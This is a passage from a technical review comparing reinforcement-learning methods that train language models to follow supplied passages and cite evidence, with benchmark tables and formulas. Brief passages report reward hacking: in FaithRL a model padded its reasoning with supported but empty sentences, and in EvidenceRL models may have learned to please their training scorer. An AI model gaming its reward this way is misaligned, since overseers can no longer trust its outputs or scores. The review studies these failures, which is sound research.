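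The FaithEval scores may conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Si and colleagues count correct choices out of all 1,000 questions. The audit uses only questions the model can answer from memory, and its update rate excludes replies that give neither the text's answer nor the remembered one. Suppose that before training, 52 of 100 replies follow the text, 30 follow memory and 18 do neither, and that after training the counts are 40, 15 and 45. Accuracy falls from 52% to 40%, but the update rate rises from 0.63 to 0.73. Context-DPO might have this effect on multiple-choice questions, since it trains a model to write a chain of sentences, not to pick an option.

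A third set of results casts doubt on the size of the drop. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Context-DPO barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's exact match on FaithEval, which went from 53.1 to 53.7. It raised the model's scores on the three parts of ConFiQA by 25.6 to 45.2 points, 1.0 to 6.5 points less than CANOE did. With Qwen3 8B, however, Context-DPO changed no score by more than 0.3 points. Since DPO worked on all five models in the audit, this looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method.

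The difference in test prompts probably explains some of CANOE's lead, because the Context-DPO model had learned to write out its steps but was asked for "just a few words".

The disagreement about GRPO is harder to explain. GRPO improved answers on true passages in both papers, but on altered passages CANOE gained more than 20 points on each of three tests, while no GRPO recipe in the audit gained more than four. CANOE's proxy reward can't be the reason, because ordinary GRPO on the same data already brought most of the improvement on short answers. Training on false passages probably explains only part of the difference, since CANOE kept most of its gain on short answers when Si and colleagues trained it on true passages alone.

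Model size could matter. The audit's GRPO runs stop at 3 billion parameters and CANOE's begin at 7 billion, so no size appears in both. Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, because DPO worked from 1.5 to 7 billion. But it might affect how many groups are silent. Before training, Llama 3 8B already gave the exact answer to 49.2% of ConFiQA's questions, which are much like CANOE's training questions, so many of its groups should have contained both successes and failures. The small Qwen had to find answers in HotpotQA prompts of about 1,400 tokens and mostly failed. The amount of training also differed. CANOE's covered 10,000 questions twice, whereas the audit's runs lasted 200 steps.

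Testing on ConFiQA favours both winners, because DPO's training pairs in the audit came from it and CANOE's training questions use the same relations. Nobody has published a CANOE score on CounterFact, where DPO's gain was much smaller. But CANOE also gained over 20 points on CNQ and FaithEval, which are less like its training data, so familiarity with the test can't fully explain its gains.

Both papers rely on matching words, which is a crude way to identify a model's answer. On 400 outputs, the audit's word matching agreed only moderately with an LLM judge (κ = 0.507, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the two authors then labelled 100 outputs, mostly ones where the two methods had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. The labels matched the judge 78 times and the word matching 53 times. DPO still beats the untrained model when the judge does the scoring, with the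 share of replies that follow the text rising from 45% to 61% on CounterFact and from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA. The scores for GRPO and SFT have not been checked this way.

Gupta and Gupta limit their claim to GRPO from a starting model that rarely produces the context's answer in training. They don't present their results as a refutation of CANOE, which they place outside that claim because of its synthetic data and tailored rewards. They also cite work in which rewarding the use of evidence did help. The limit is fair for the four recipes with true passages. It fits the run with the counterfactual reward less well, but that is one run of one small model.

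An experiment on CANOE's own data could settle much of this. For each false passage, the software has both the planted answer and the true one it replaced, which is all Context-DPO's templates need. Someone could train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same passages, once with GRPO and once with DPO, and test both versions with the same prompt on questions unlike those in either training set. Neither group has run that comparison.

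## Rewarding the use of evidence and the steps of reasoning

Most of the GRPO training described so far scores only the model's final answer. A model that gets the right answer from memory, by luck or through a made-up step therefore receives the same reward as one that reads the text carefully.

Suppose a passage says that Super Mario comes from Japan and that Tokyo is Japan's capital. A model asked for the capital of the country where the series originated might write, "The series comes from Japan, and Japan's capital is Tokyo," and answer "Tokyo". It might also write, "The passage says the first game went on sale in Tokyo, so the series comes from there," and give the same answer, though the passage doesn't mention sales. Exact match gives both responses a 1, and GRPO then makes every word of both more likely, including the invented sale. CANOE alters passages so that answers from memory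 are penalized, but this doesn't penalize an invented step that happens to lead to the planted answer.

For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step in 437 chains of thought from ten models. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. LLM judges had disagreed about these 437 chains, so the figure may not hold for ordinary output. *GRACE* counts a step as faithful if the supplied text supports it or if it follows from the text. A step can meet this standard even if it played no part in producing the answer.

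### Invented steps behind right answers

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. One was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On NewsQA, an LLM judge found 67.4% of this model's answers faithful, but only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unfaithful sentences. Some of those sentences were harmless transitions. When the judge checked only the sentences that mattered most for the answer, 39.1% of the chains were free of errors.

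Nie and colleagues tested whether invented steps do harm when the answer is right by having GPT-5.2 write new questions about those steps. The small model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions. This rate is close to a worst case, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each example and the researchers kept the one that the small model failed most often.

They then trained the model with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set of multi-step questions, and rewarded only right answers. As training went on, its answers on NewsQA became more faithful, but its reasoning became less faithful.

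### Scoring and redoing single steps

Their alternative, FaithRL, adds two signals. The first scores each sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If the answer is right, HHEM-2.1, a small trained model that detects hallucinations, gives each sentence +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not. The learned scorer therefore only affects responses that pass the rule-based check of the answer.

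The second signal comes from redoing part of the response. The software cuts the reasoning just before the first unfaithful sentence, the model writes a new continuation from there, and both versions go into the GRPO group. If the original earns −1 overall and the new version +1, their shared opening gets an average of 0. The unfaithful continuation gets −1 and its replacement +1, so training acts mainly on the part where the versions differ.

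The model learned to exploit the sentence scores by writing supported sentences that added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore deduct 0.2 each time a supported sentence returns to the same earlier sentence, and also penalize repeated phrases.

The next table shows results averaged over five question-answering sets. Faithfulness is the percentage of answers that an LLM judge found faithful, and F1 is word overlap with the reference answer.

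| Model and measure | Untrained | GRPO, answer only | GRPO with step signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B: faithfulness | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B: F1 | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B: faithfulness | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B: F1 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: faithfulness | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: F1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

The reasoning also became more faithful. Among responses with correct answers on NewsQA, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The judge was Qwen3-32B rather than the scorer used in training, which makes the result more credible.

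The answer-only runs may be a weak comparison. Rewarding right answers lowered the first model's F1 by 6 points, which suggests something went wrong in training. For Qwen3-1.7B, answer-only GRPO also produced about eight times as many tokens as the step-level method, and responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. Some of the step-level method's lead may therefore come from keeping responses short.

Redoing the reasoning seems to matter more than scoring it. Without the redone reasoning, the first model's faithfulness was 67.2, barely above the untrained model's, although its F1 still rose to 54.3.

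### Another method called FaithRL

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, use the same name for a different method. They train mainly on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require linking two to four facts, in a version where some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. Their reward depends on how good the model was before training. If it was right with frequency $x_0$ and wrong with frequency $y_0$, then

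$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a right answer, or for declining an unanswerable question} \\ 0 & \text{for declining an answerable question} \\ -x_0 & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 59.2% of the MuSiQue questions and wrong on 16.3%. With these values, a right answer gets a reward of 0.163 and a wrong one gets −0.592. If a question is answerable, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above 78%. In the MiMo and Qwen3 experiments, which gave a small reward for declining and no penalty for a wrong answer, this threshold was 10%.

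The second part of the method changes how much credit each step receives. Ordinary GRPO applies a response's advantage $A$ to all of its words. Here, the software multiplies it by a weight $M$ for each step $s$:

$$M(s) = \begin{cases} V(s) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ 1 - V(s) & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

$V(s)$ is 1 if the required evidence supports the step and 0 if not. In a good response, only the supported steps become likelier. In a bad one, only the unsupported steps become less likely, so the model isn't penalized for sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. (A softer version leaves the other steps some weight, but it worked less well.)

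To check whether each step is supported, Llama 3.3 70B compares it with a list of the facts needed to answer the question, which the model generated earlier from MuSiQue's annotations. This check is stricter than contextual faithfulness, because a true statement from an irrelevant part of the passage doesn't count as supported.

During training, the share of supported reasoning steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, while ordinary GRPO did not change it meaningfully. The same judge apparently provided both the training signal and this measurement. Averaged over three test sets, the model answered correctly 82.4% of the time and incorrectly 7.3%, compared with 82.8% and 14.4% after ordinary GRPO.

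Most of the drop in errors came from the outcome reward. With this reward but no step weights, the model was wrong 8.8% of the time and right 79.8% of the time. Adding the step weights removed a few more errors and recovered most of the correct answers that had been lost.

The averages also obscure a drop in accuracy on answerable questions, because they count declining an unanswerable question as right. Qwen2.5-7B answered 54.2% of MuSiQue's answerable questions correctly, compared with 65.9% after ordinary GRPO, and declined 36.7% of them, compared with 10.6%. Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller drop in accuracy, from 68.9% to 65.3%.

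### How much harm answer-only rewards do

Pham and colleagues compared an answer reward alone and combined with a step reward on Qwen3 models of three sizes. The answer reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the stored answer. The step reward comes from another Qwen3 model, which they trained on 6,915 chains of thought that three LLM judges had labelled. The table shows the average percentage of steps that Qwen3.5-27B judged faithful, and F1 on questions that require linking facts from several passages.

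| Model and measure | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B: faithful steps | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 1.7B: F1 | 17.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 4B: faithful steps | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 4B: F1 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 8B: faithful steps | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 8B: F1 | 53.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 |

The answer reward clearly made the smallest model's reasoning less faithful, but the changes in the larger models were small and in opposite directions. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern. However, the first judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was also one of the three models that produced the training labels, and another of the three was a Gemma 4 model. Some of the gain from the step reward could therefore reflect tendencies these models share.

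*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the harm is not general. Its system, CRAFT, trains a model to write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. Fixed rules check the format, compare the list with the stored supporting documents and require an exact match for the answer. An LLM judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, adds four yes-or-no checks, including whether the cited documents support the reasoning.

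In one experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the document list and the judge, which left only rewards for the format and the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of responses with faithful reasoning still rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and from 86.7% to 91.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, it fell from 93.7% to 93.0%.

Answer-only rewards therefore sometimes make reasoning worse, most clearly in models below 2 billion parameters. These experiments differ too much in their models and training settings to tell whether model size is the main cause.

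### Naming the evidence first

Checking whether the text supports each reasoning step doesn't help much if the model never finds the right part of a long document. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) argue in *LongRLVR* that rewarding only the answer is a poor way to teach a model to find that part. Their software divides a document into numbered chunks, and before answering, the model lists the chunks it considers relevant.

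Suppose a question requires several chunks. Selecting one of them improves the answer only if the model also selects the others. Let $p_j$ be the chance that the model selects needed chunk $j$, and $s_j$ the internal score that controls this chance. They show that

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{ans}]}{\partial s_j} \le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar{\delta}_j \Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

The left side is the strength of the learning signal for selecting the chunk. On the right, $\bar{\delta}_j$ is the most that the chunk can add to the answer reward, and $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the event that the model has already selected the other chunks that make this one useful.

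For example, suppose a question needs four chunks, the model selects each independently 10% of the time, and only a complete set earns the reward of 1. The signal for any one chunk is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.00009. A separate reward of 1 for each needed chunk adds a signal of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, which is a thousand times as large because it doesn't depend on the other selections.

The argument assumes that the answer reward depends only on which needed chunks the model selects. But the model still has the whole document in its input when it answers, so it could use a chunk it didn't list or ignore one it did. Even so, the experiments fit the prediction, since the share of needed chunks that the model listed soon stopped rising with an answer-only reward.

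The actual reward for the list uses an F-score, which combines precision (the share of listed chunks that are needed) and recall (the share of needed chunks that are listed):

$$F = \frac{5 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{4 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad r_{ctx} = 0.1\,F + 0.9\,r_{ans}\,F$$

If a question needs two chunks, listing both along with two irrelevant ones gives an F of 0.83, while listing only one of the two gives 0.56. Missing evidence lowers the score more than extra evidence does. The total reward is $r_{ans} + r_{ctx}$, so a right answer gets 2 with a perfect list and 1 with a useless list, while a wrong answer with a perfect list gets only 0.1.

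The model Qwen3-235B wrote the 46,000 synthetic training questions from books, scientific papers and computer code, along with the answers and the lists of needed chunks. It also rated the results, and only questions rated above 9 out of 10 stayed in the data.

The next table shows accuracy on three tests of questions about long texts.

| Model and training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
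|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, answer reward | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, answer and chunk reward | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer reward | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer and chunk reward | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |

Both rewards are necessary. When Chen, Shieh and Bing rewarded only the list, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model on LongBench v2 rose quickly, then declined. These tests measure whether a model finds and uses evidence, not whether it follows a passage that contradicts its memory, so the gains may not carry over to knowledge conflicts.

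### Rewarding dependence on the passage

A model can list the right document and still answer from memory. CTRL-RAG, which Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *CTRL-RAG*, tests for this by comparing the probability of a response with and without the evidence. Let $D$ be all the documents supplied with question $q$, and $D^+$ those that support the answer. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

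$$E(y) = \log P(y|q,D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y|q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

$$R(y) = \frac{E(y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{E(y) > \tau\}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The software removes each supporting document in turn and keeps the case where the response becomes least likely. $E(y)$ is high if the model would be unlikely to write the response without that document. The threshold $\tau$ sets small and negative values to zero.

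Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −20 with all the documents and −50 without the most important one. Then $E$ is 30 and the reward is 3. If the model adds 20 tokens of invented remarks that are equally likely with or without that document, $E$ stays at 30 and the reward falls to 2.74. CANOE's proxy reward would not change. But the penalty is small, and it applies equally to a useful remark that doesn't depend on the document.

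Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ is meant to stop the model from getting a higher reward by writing more. When Tan and colleagues left out this division, the model became so wordy and repetitive that it kept reaching the length limit. Dividing by $T$ prevented that but slowed learning.

A response can depend heavily on a document and still be wrong, so the full method rescales $R$ to between 0 and 1 within each group and then multiplies it by a rule-based reward. This reward is 1 if the response contains the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

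The next table shows average accuracy on seven tests for two Qwen3 models that reason before answering. One test, PRGB, replaces facts in the documents with placeholders so that memorized facts help little.

| Training | 8B: average | 8B: PRGB | 30B: average | 30B: PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| SFT, then answer reward | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| SFT, then dependence reward | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
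| SFT, then both multiplied | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

In these results, the dependence reward's lead over the answer reward is larger on PRGB, the test closest to faithfulness, than it is on average. Tan and colleagues claim a lead of more than 3 points on PRGB in every comparison, but in their own results the 8B model scored 76.6 with either reward when it answered without reasoning first.

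During training, the model's accuracy improved when it was given the documents and stayed about the same when it wasn't, so it got better at using the text rather than learning more facts. In a single run on a much smaller model, Gupta and Gupta's audit found that a similar reward had only a small effect.

### Rules, scorers and labels

These methods combine fixed rules with learned scores in different proportions, and only one relies on questions and evidence labels that a language model wrote.

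| Method | Fixed rule | Model's score | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithRL (Nie and colleagues) | Right answer, repeated phrases | Support for each sentence, similarity between sentences | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | Detecting "I don't know" | Right answer, support for each step | MuSiQue, with evidence rewritten by Llama |
| Step reward (Pham and colleagues) | Word overlap with the answer | Support for each step | Existing question sets for answers, LLM judges for steps |
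| LongRLVR | Match with the stored chunks | None for the evidence | Synthetic, from Qwen3-235B |
| CTRL-RAG | Response contains the stored answer | Dependence on documents, from the trained model's own probabilities | HotpotQA and MuSiQue |
| CRAFT | Format, cited documents, exact match | Four checks by an LLM judge | HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| EvidenceRL | Format, exact match in law | Similarity of diagnoses, support for the reasoning | Hospital records and a bar exam |

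(2WikiMultiHopQA is partly synthetic as well, since its makers generated the questions from templates and used Wikidata triples, much as CANOE does.)

A learned scorer can assess properties that no simple rule can check. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train models to diagnose heart disease from hospital records and to answer questions from the American bar exam. An entailment model, a network that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares the trained model's reasoning with each section of the record. The reward uses the strongest result from any section, whether support or contradiction, and gives it twice the weight of a correct answer.

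In the medical test, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the record fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. When Tamo and colleagues rewarded only the format and correct diagnoses, the model's score for support was 0.564, compared with 0.770 under the full reward. The full reward lowered accuracy slightly, with F1 falling from 57.5 to 54.5.

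Some of this improvement may be specific to the scorer used in training. With a different entailment model as the judge, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 1.0 to 16.0 points across five models, compared with 5.3 to 29.8 points with the original scorer. Tamo and colleagues attribute the difference to the second judge's lack of medical training, but the same pattern would appear if the models had partly learned to produce outputs that the first scorer rates highly, whether or not the diagnoses were better supported.

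Judging whether a single step is faithful is also hard. On the human-labelled chains from Pham and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 81.5, and a Qwen3-8B model trained for the task reached 71.2. These cases were deliberately difficult, but training can push a model towards the kinds of step that its scorer misjudges.

CRAFT offers the best evidence on how much a judge adds to good rules. On MuSiQue, rules alone raised the share of responses with faithful reasoning from 58.5% to 82.0%, and adding the judge raised it to 83.9%. Across all of CRAFT's tests, the judge added an average of 1.9 points. The judge used in training also scored these results, although it agreed with human labels on 93% of 500 MuSiQue responses. For questions with known supporting documents, rules may therefore provide most of the benefit without a learned scorer.

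However, rules that check evidence depend on the quality of the stored labels. When Chen, Shieh and Bing trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the worst-rated of their synthetic questions instead of the best, its score on LongBench v2 fell from 38.6 to 34.8, which was still higher than the 32.4 from the answer-only reward.

CANOE could use a rule of this kind with little extra work. When its software mixes passages from several samples, it can identify which one contains the answer, so it could reward the model for naming that passage. Si and colleagues report no such experiment. The rule would give the model more practice at finding evidence, but it would still accept a long answer that names the right passage and then adds an invented detail.

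## When the supplied text is wrong or texts disagree

CANOE rewards a model for agreeing with the supplied text, and half of its training passages are false. A model trained this way may learn to defer to any passage, including an outdated web page or one planted to mislead. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search answers included advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to pages the system had retrieved, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article.

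On FaithEval, Llama 3 8B chose the false option supported by the passage 22.6 percentage points more often after CANOE training. A student who wanted the right answer could therefore get a wrong one up to 22.6 percentage points more often.

### When the text is the authority

The usual reply is that in many tasks the supplied text determines the correct answer. Si and colleagues give the example of legal summaries, which must reflect the documents without distortion. If a contract sets a notice period of 60 days, "60 days" is the right answer even if most contracts say 30, and the model has no memory of that contract to use instead. On this view, false passages are a training device, and rewarding a model for following them doesn't imply that it should believe false web pages.

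Si and colleagues also ran a test without passages, where training left the models' accuracy about the same. This doesn't show how the models handle a wrong passage, because a model can know an answer and still not use it when a passage says something else.

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o mini answered 81.7% of their TriviaQA questions correctly without a document, but only 12.3% of the same questions when given a false one. A model that deferred to every passage it was given could still pass CANOE's no-passage test.

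CANOE prompts the model to refer to the passage, so a model that follows a false passage is doing what the user asked. Si and colleagues don't report what the trained model does when a user asks whether a passage is true, or asks for the correct answer regardless of what the passage says.

### How models answer when retrieval goes wrong

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "context compliance" for cases where retrieved text controls the answer even though it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions from TruthfulQA. The only retrieved text for each question was the most common misconception about it, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model answered 15.0% correctly. This is a worst case, since a real search would usually return several pages. The researchers also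 didn't ask the same questions without the text, so some of the errors may come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

The larger experiment uses 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.9% correctly with the original passages, 63.0% with the altered ones, and 44.7% with no passage. The altered passages therefore helped overall, probably because many contained other clues to the answer, and ignoring every suspicious text would have been a poor strategy here.

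Chen, Qian and colleagues then prompted the model to go step by step, stating the text's answer, stating its own, comparing them, isolating the disputed claim and resolving the conflict. Accuracy rose to 78.1% on the altered passages but fell to 67.2% on the originals. A simpler instruction to override the text when it conflicts with established facts reached 73.5% on the altered passages, so permission to disagree accounts for much of the gain. Three Claude models gained 2.2 to 4.6 points from the step-by-step prompt. They had started much higher, at 76% to 79%, perhaps because the alterations, which Gemini wrote, misled Gemini most.

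Which prompt is better depends on how often the passages are right. If a share $f$ of them are right, the ordinary prompt scores $84.9f + 63.0(1-f)$ and the longer one scores $67.2f + 78.1(1-f)$. The scores are equal at $f = 0.46$, so the ordinary prompt scores higher if the search system returns correct passages more often than that.

### Why a fixed rule of trust loses

Pham and Tran turn this into a general argument. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1, and declining to answer 0. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the answer given by the context is right. If a method treats the context the same way whatever $\pi$ is, its expected score is

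$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S(1) + (1-\pi)\, S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when contexts are right and $S(0)$ its score when they are wrong. On a graph, this is a straight line. Somebody who knows $\pi$ can choose the best method for that value, and the best scores together form a convex curve that no single line rises above. A fixed rule therefore falls short wherever another method does better.

The proof doesn't show how large the shortfall is. It also assumes that the proportion of right and wrong contexts can change but that what each kind looks like stays the same. An attacker who writes more convincing false pages would break that assumption. The argument is still compatible with the reply about contracts, because if the user wants to know what the contract says, $\pi$ is 1 by definition and always following the text is the best rule.

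Suppose a text is right 70% of the time and the model's memory is right 60% of the time, independently. Both are right in 42% of cases, only the text in 28%, only the memory in 18% and neither in 12%. A model that always followed the text would be right 70% of the time, while one that answered correctly whenever at least one source was right would reach 88%.

To reach 88%, the model needs evidence about each question as well as the general odds, because the odds alone favor the text in every disagreement. Suppose the model gives the same answer from memory each time it is asked, and this happens three times as often when only the memory is right as when only the text is. The odds between text and memory then change from 28:18 to 28:54, and the model should answer from memory. If texts were right 95% of the time, the odds would start at 38:3 and the same evidence would only bring them to 38:9,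 so the model should still follow the text.

### Right, missing, wrong and mixed contexts

To test the argument, Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE, which is unrelated to the GRACE of Pham, Le and Luu, a collection of labelled reasoning steps. The contexts are lists of Wikidata facts, not prose. Each of the 675 questions is paired with four contexts: one with the right facts, one with a needed fact missing, one with that fact replaced by a false one, and one with both the right and the false fact. Since the question stays the same, only the context can explain a change in the score.

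Pham and Tran ran thirteen existing methods with Llama 3.1 8B. The plain reader is a single prompt that lets the model use both the context and its memory. FaithfulRAG looks for conflicts, then answers from the context. AdaCAD strengthens the context's influence on each word. Astute RAG has the model write down its own knowledge and weigh it against the context. GenRead uses only text the model wrote itself. The table shows the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

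| Method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
| FaithfulRAG | 60.9 | 25.2 | −66.4 | 37.2 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | 11.3 | −8.9 | 16.4 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Pham and Tran's method | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 |

Eleven of the thirteen methods scored above 50 with right contexts but below −18 with wrong ones. The other two, Astute RAG and GenRead, lost less with wrong contexts but did poorly with right ones.

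AdaCAD shows why a measure of disagreement can't replace knowledge of which source is reliable. It compares the model's next-word scores with the context, $\ell_{with}$, and without it, $\ell_{without}$, and chooses words by

$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{with} - \alpha\,\ell_{without}$$

The weight $\alpha$ grows as the two sets of predictions diverge. When the context was wrong, the push towards it was about as strong on questions the model could answer from memory (average $\alpha$ of 0.345 at the first word) as on questions it got wrong from memory (0.343). On the 267 questions the model could answer from memory, the plain reader mostly declined to answer and gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for AdaCAD.

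None of the thirteen methods is CANOE, so these results don't measure the effect of its training. But CANOE's reward also trains a model to apply a fixed rule, to follow the text, and the argument about straight lines applies to any such rule.

### A setting for how far to trust the text

Pham and Tran's own method has the model write short notes of what it knows about the question, in six separate runs. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it. The model then states the context's answer and its own, and a classifier estimates each answer's probability $P$ of being right. The classifier's training data had right contexts a quarter of the time ($\pi_0 = 0.25$). For any other share $\pi$, the software adjusts the probability of an answer that comes from the context:

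$$\text{logit}\, P' = \text{logit}\, P + \text{logit}\, \pi - \text{logit}\, \pi_0, \qquad \text{logit}\, p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $P$ is 0.4 and the user expects 75% of contexts to be right, the odds are multiplied by nine, which raises $P'$ to 0.86. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

Over all four versions of the questions, the method scored 35.0 with Llama, and the best of the thirteen other methods scored 27.5. With Qwen3.5-35B, it scored 45.3, and the best of the nine other methods that Pham and Tran ran on that model scored 29.4. In mixtures of right and wrong contexts, the method's lead with Qwen fell from 25.7 points when 10% of the contexts were right to 1.5 points when 99% were right. The system was given the true share of right contexts in these mixtures, which a user would have to estimate.

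Most of the gain comes from the notes. Without them, Qwen's score fell to 23.6, about the same as the plain reader's. With wrong contexts, the plain reader correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions that Qwen could answer from memory, compared with 67.0% when the notes were used. So the model often has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it after reading a false context.

The method did worse on other tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain planted errors, it scored −29.1 with Llama. GenRead scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and declining 62% of the questions. On a set of questions about housing law, the method scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4. Qwen's own answers to these questions were mostly wrong, so the facts it remembered couldn't correct a bad text.

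### Training on right and wrong texts together

A model could also learn in training when to distrust a text. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest direct evidence for the objection to CANOE. Its prompts contain several worked examples of a false rule, with hints that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory, followed by a question about the real world. Two established ways of fine-tuning models to follow examples in a prompt lowered the share of true answers by up to 14.95 percentage points. Training on valid and invalid examples together raised the share by an average of 9.2 points over the untrained models and made the models better at following valid examples. The size of the effect may not carry over to CANOE, which uses passages and reinforcement learning rather than worked examples and fine-tuning.

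Training only on misleading texts causes the opposite problem. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, found that DPO on misleading hints alone made Llama 3.2 3B slightly better at resisting them but much worse at using correct ones. They then trained with equal weight on misleading hints, correct hints, irrelevant hints and questions with no hint. Their method, called SCOPE, is unrelated to the SCOPE of Duong and colleagues. It reduced the share of otherwise correct answers that a misleading hint overturned from 31.5% to 20.6%, without lowering accuracy in the other three conditions.

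CANOE's software could produce similar data from its false passages. It could reward the passage's false answer for questions about what the passage says, and the true answer for questions about the facts. Si and colleagues don't report trying this. Questions about the facts would teach judgment only where the model already knows the answer. Otherwise, they would either provide no training signal or reward a lucky guess.

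*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for this purpose. In their system, Knowledgeable-R1, the model answers each question with and without the retrieved text, and the rewards are compared. They report a gain of 22.89% over earlier methods with counterfactual texts, and no loss when the text is accurate. But the method covers only conflicts between a text and the model's memory. When texts also contradict one another, the model has to learn to handle both kinds of conflict in a single training run.

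### How one kind of conflict can crowd out another

In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on both kinds of conflict at once. They first asked the model each question without documents. For memory conflicts, if it had answered correctly, they supplied only false documents, which it had to reject. If it had answered wrongly, they supplied a single true document, which it had to accept. For conflicts between texts, they supplied one true document and one to three false ones. An answer that exactly matched the true one earned a reward of 1, so unlike CANOE, ReCon never rewards a model for repeating a false passage.

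GRPO's updates are proportional to the advantages, so a kind of question with larger advantages has more influence on the model. Ma and colleagues measure this influence for each kind $t$ as the average size of its advantages, ignoring their sign:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{G\,|Q_t|} \sum_{q \in Q_t} \sum_{k=1}^{G} |A_{q,k}|$$

Here $Q_t$ is the set of questions of that kind in the current batch, and $G$ is the number of answers to each question. With rewards of 0 and 1, a question with a share $p$ of right answers contributes $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.98 when two of five answers are right and 0 when all or none are. $S_t$ therefore depends mostly on how many questions get both right and wrong answers.

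Suppose a batch has ten questions about disagreeing texts and ten about memory, with five answers to each. Six of the questions about disagreeing texts and three of the questions about memory get two right answers. The answers to each remaining question are all right or all wrong. The averages are then 0.59 for disagreeing texts and 0.29 for memory, so the questions about disagreeing texts supply two thirds of the signal although they are half of the batch.

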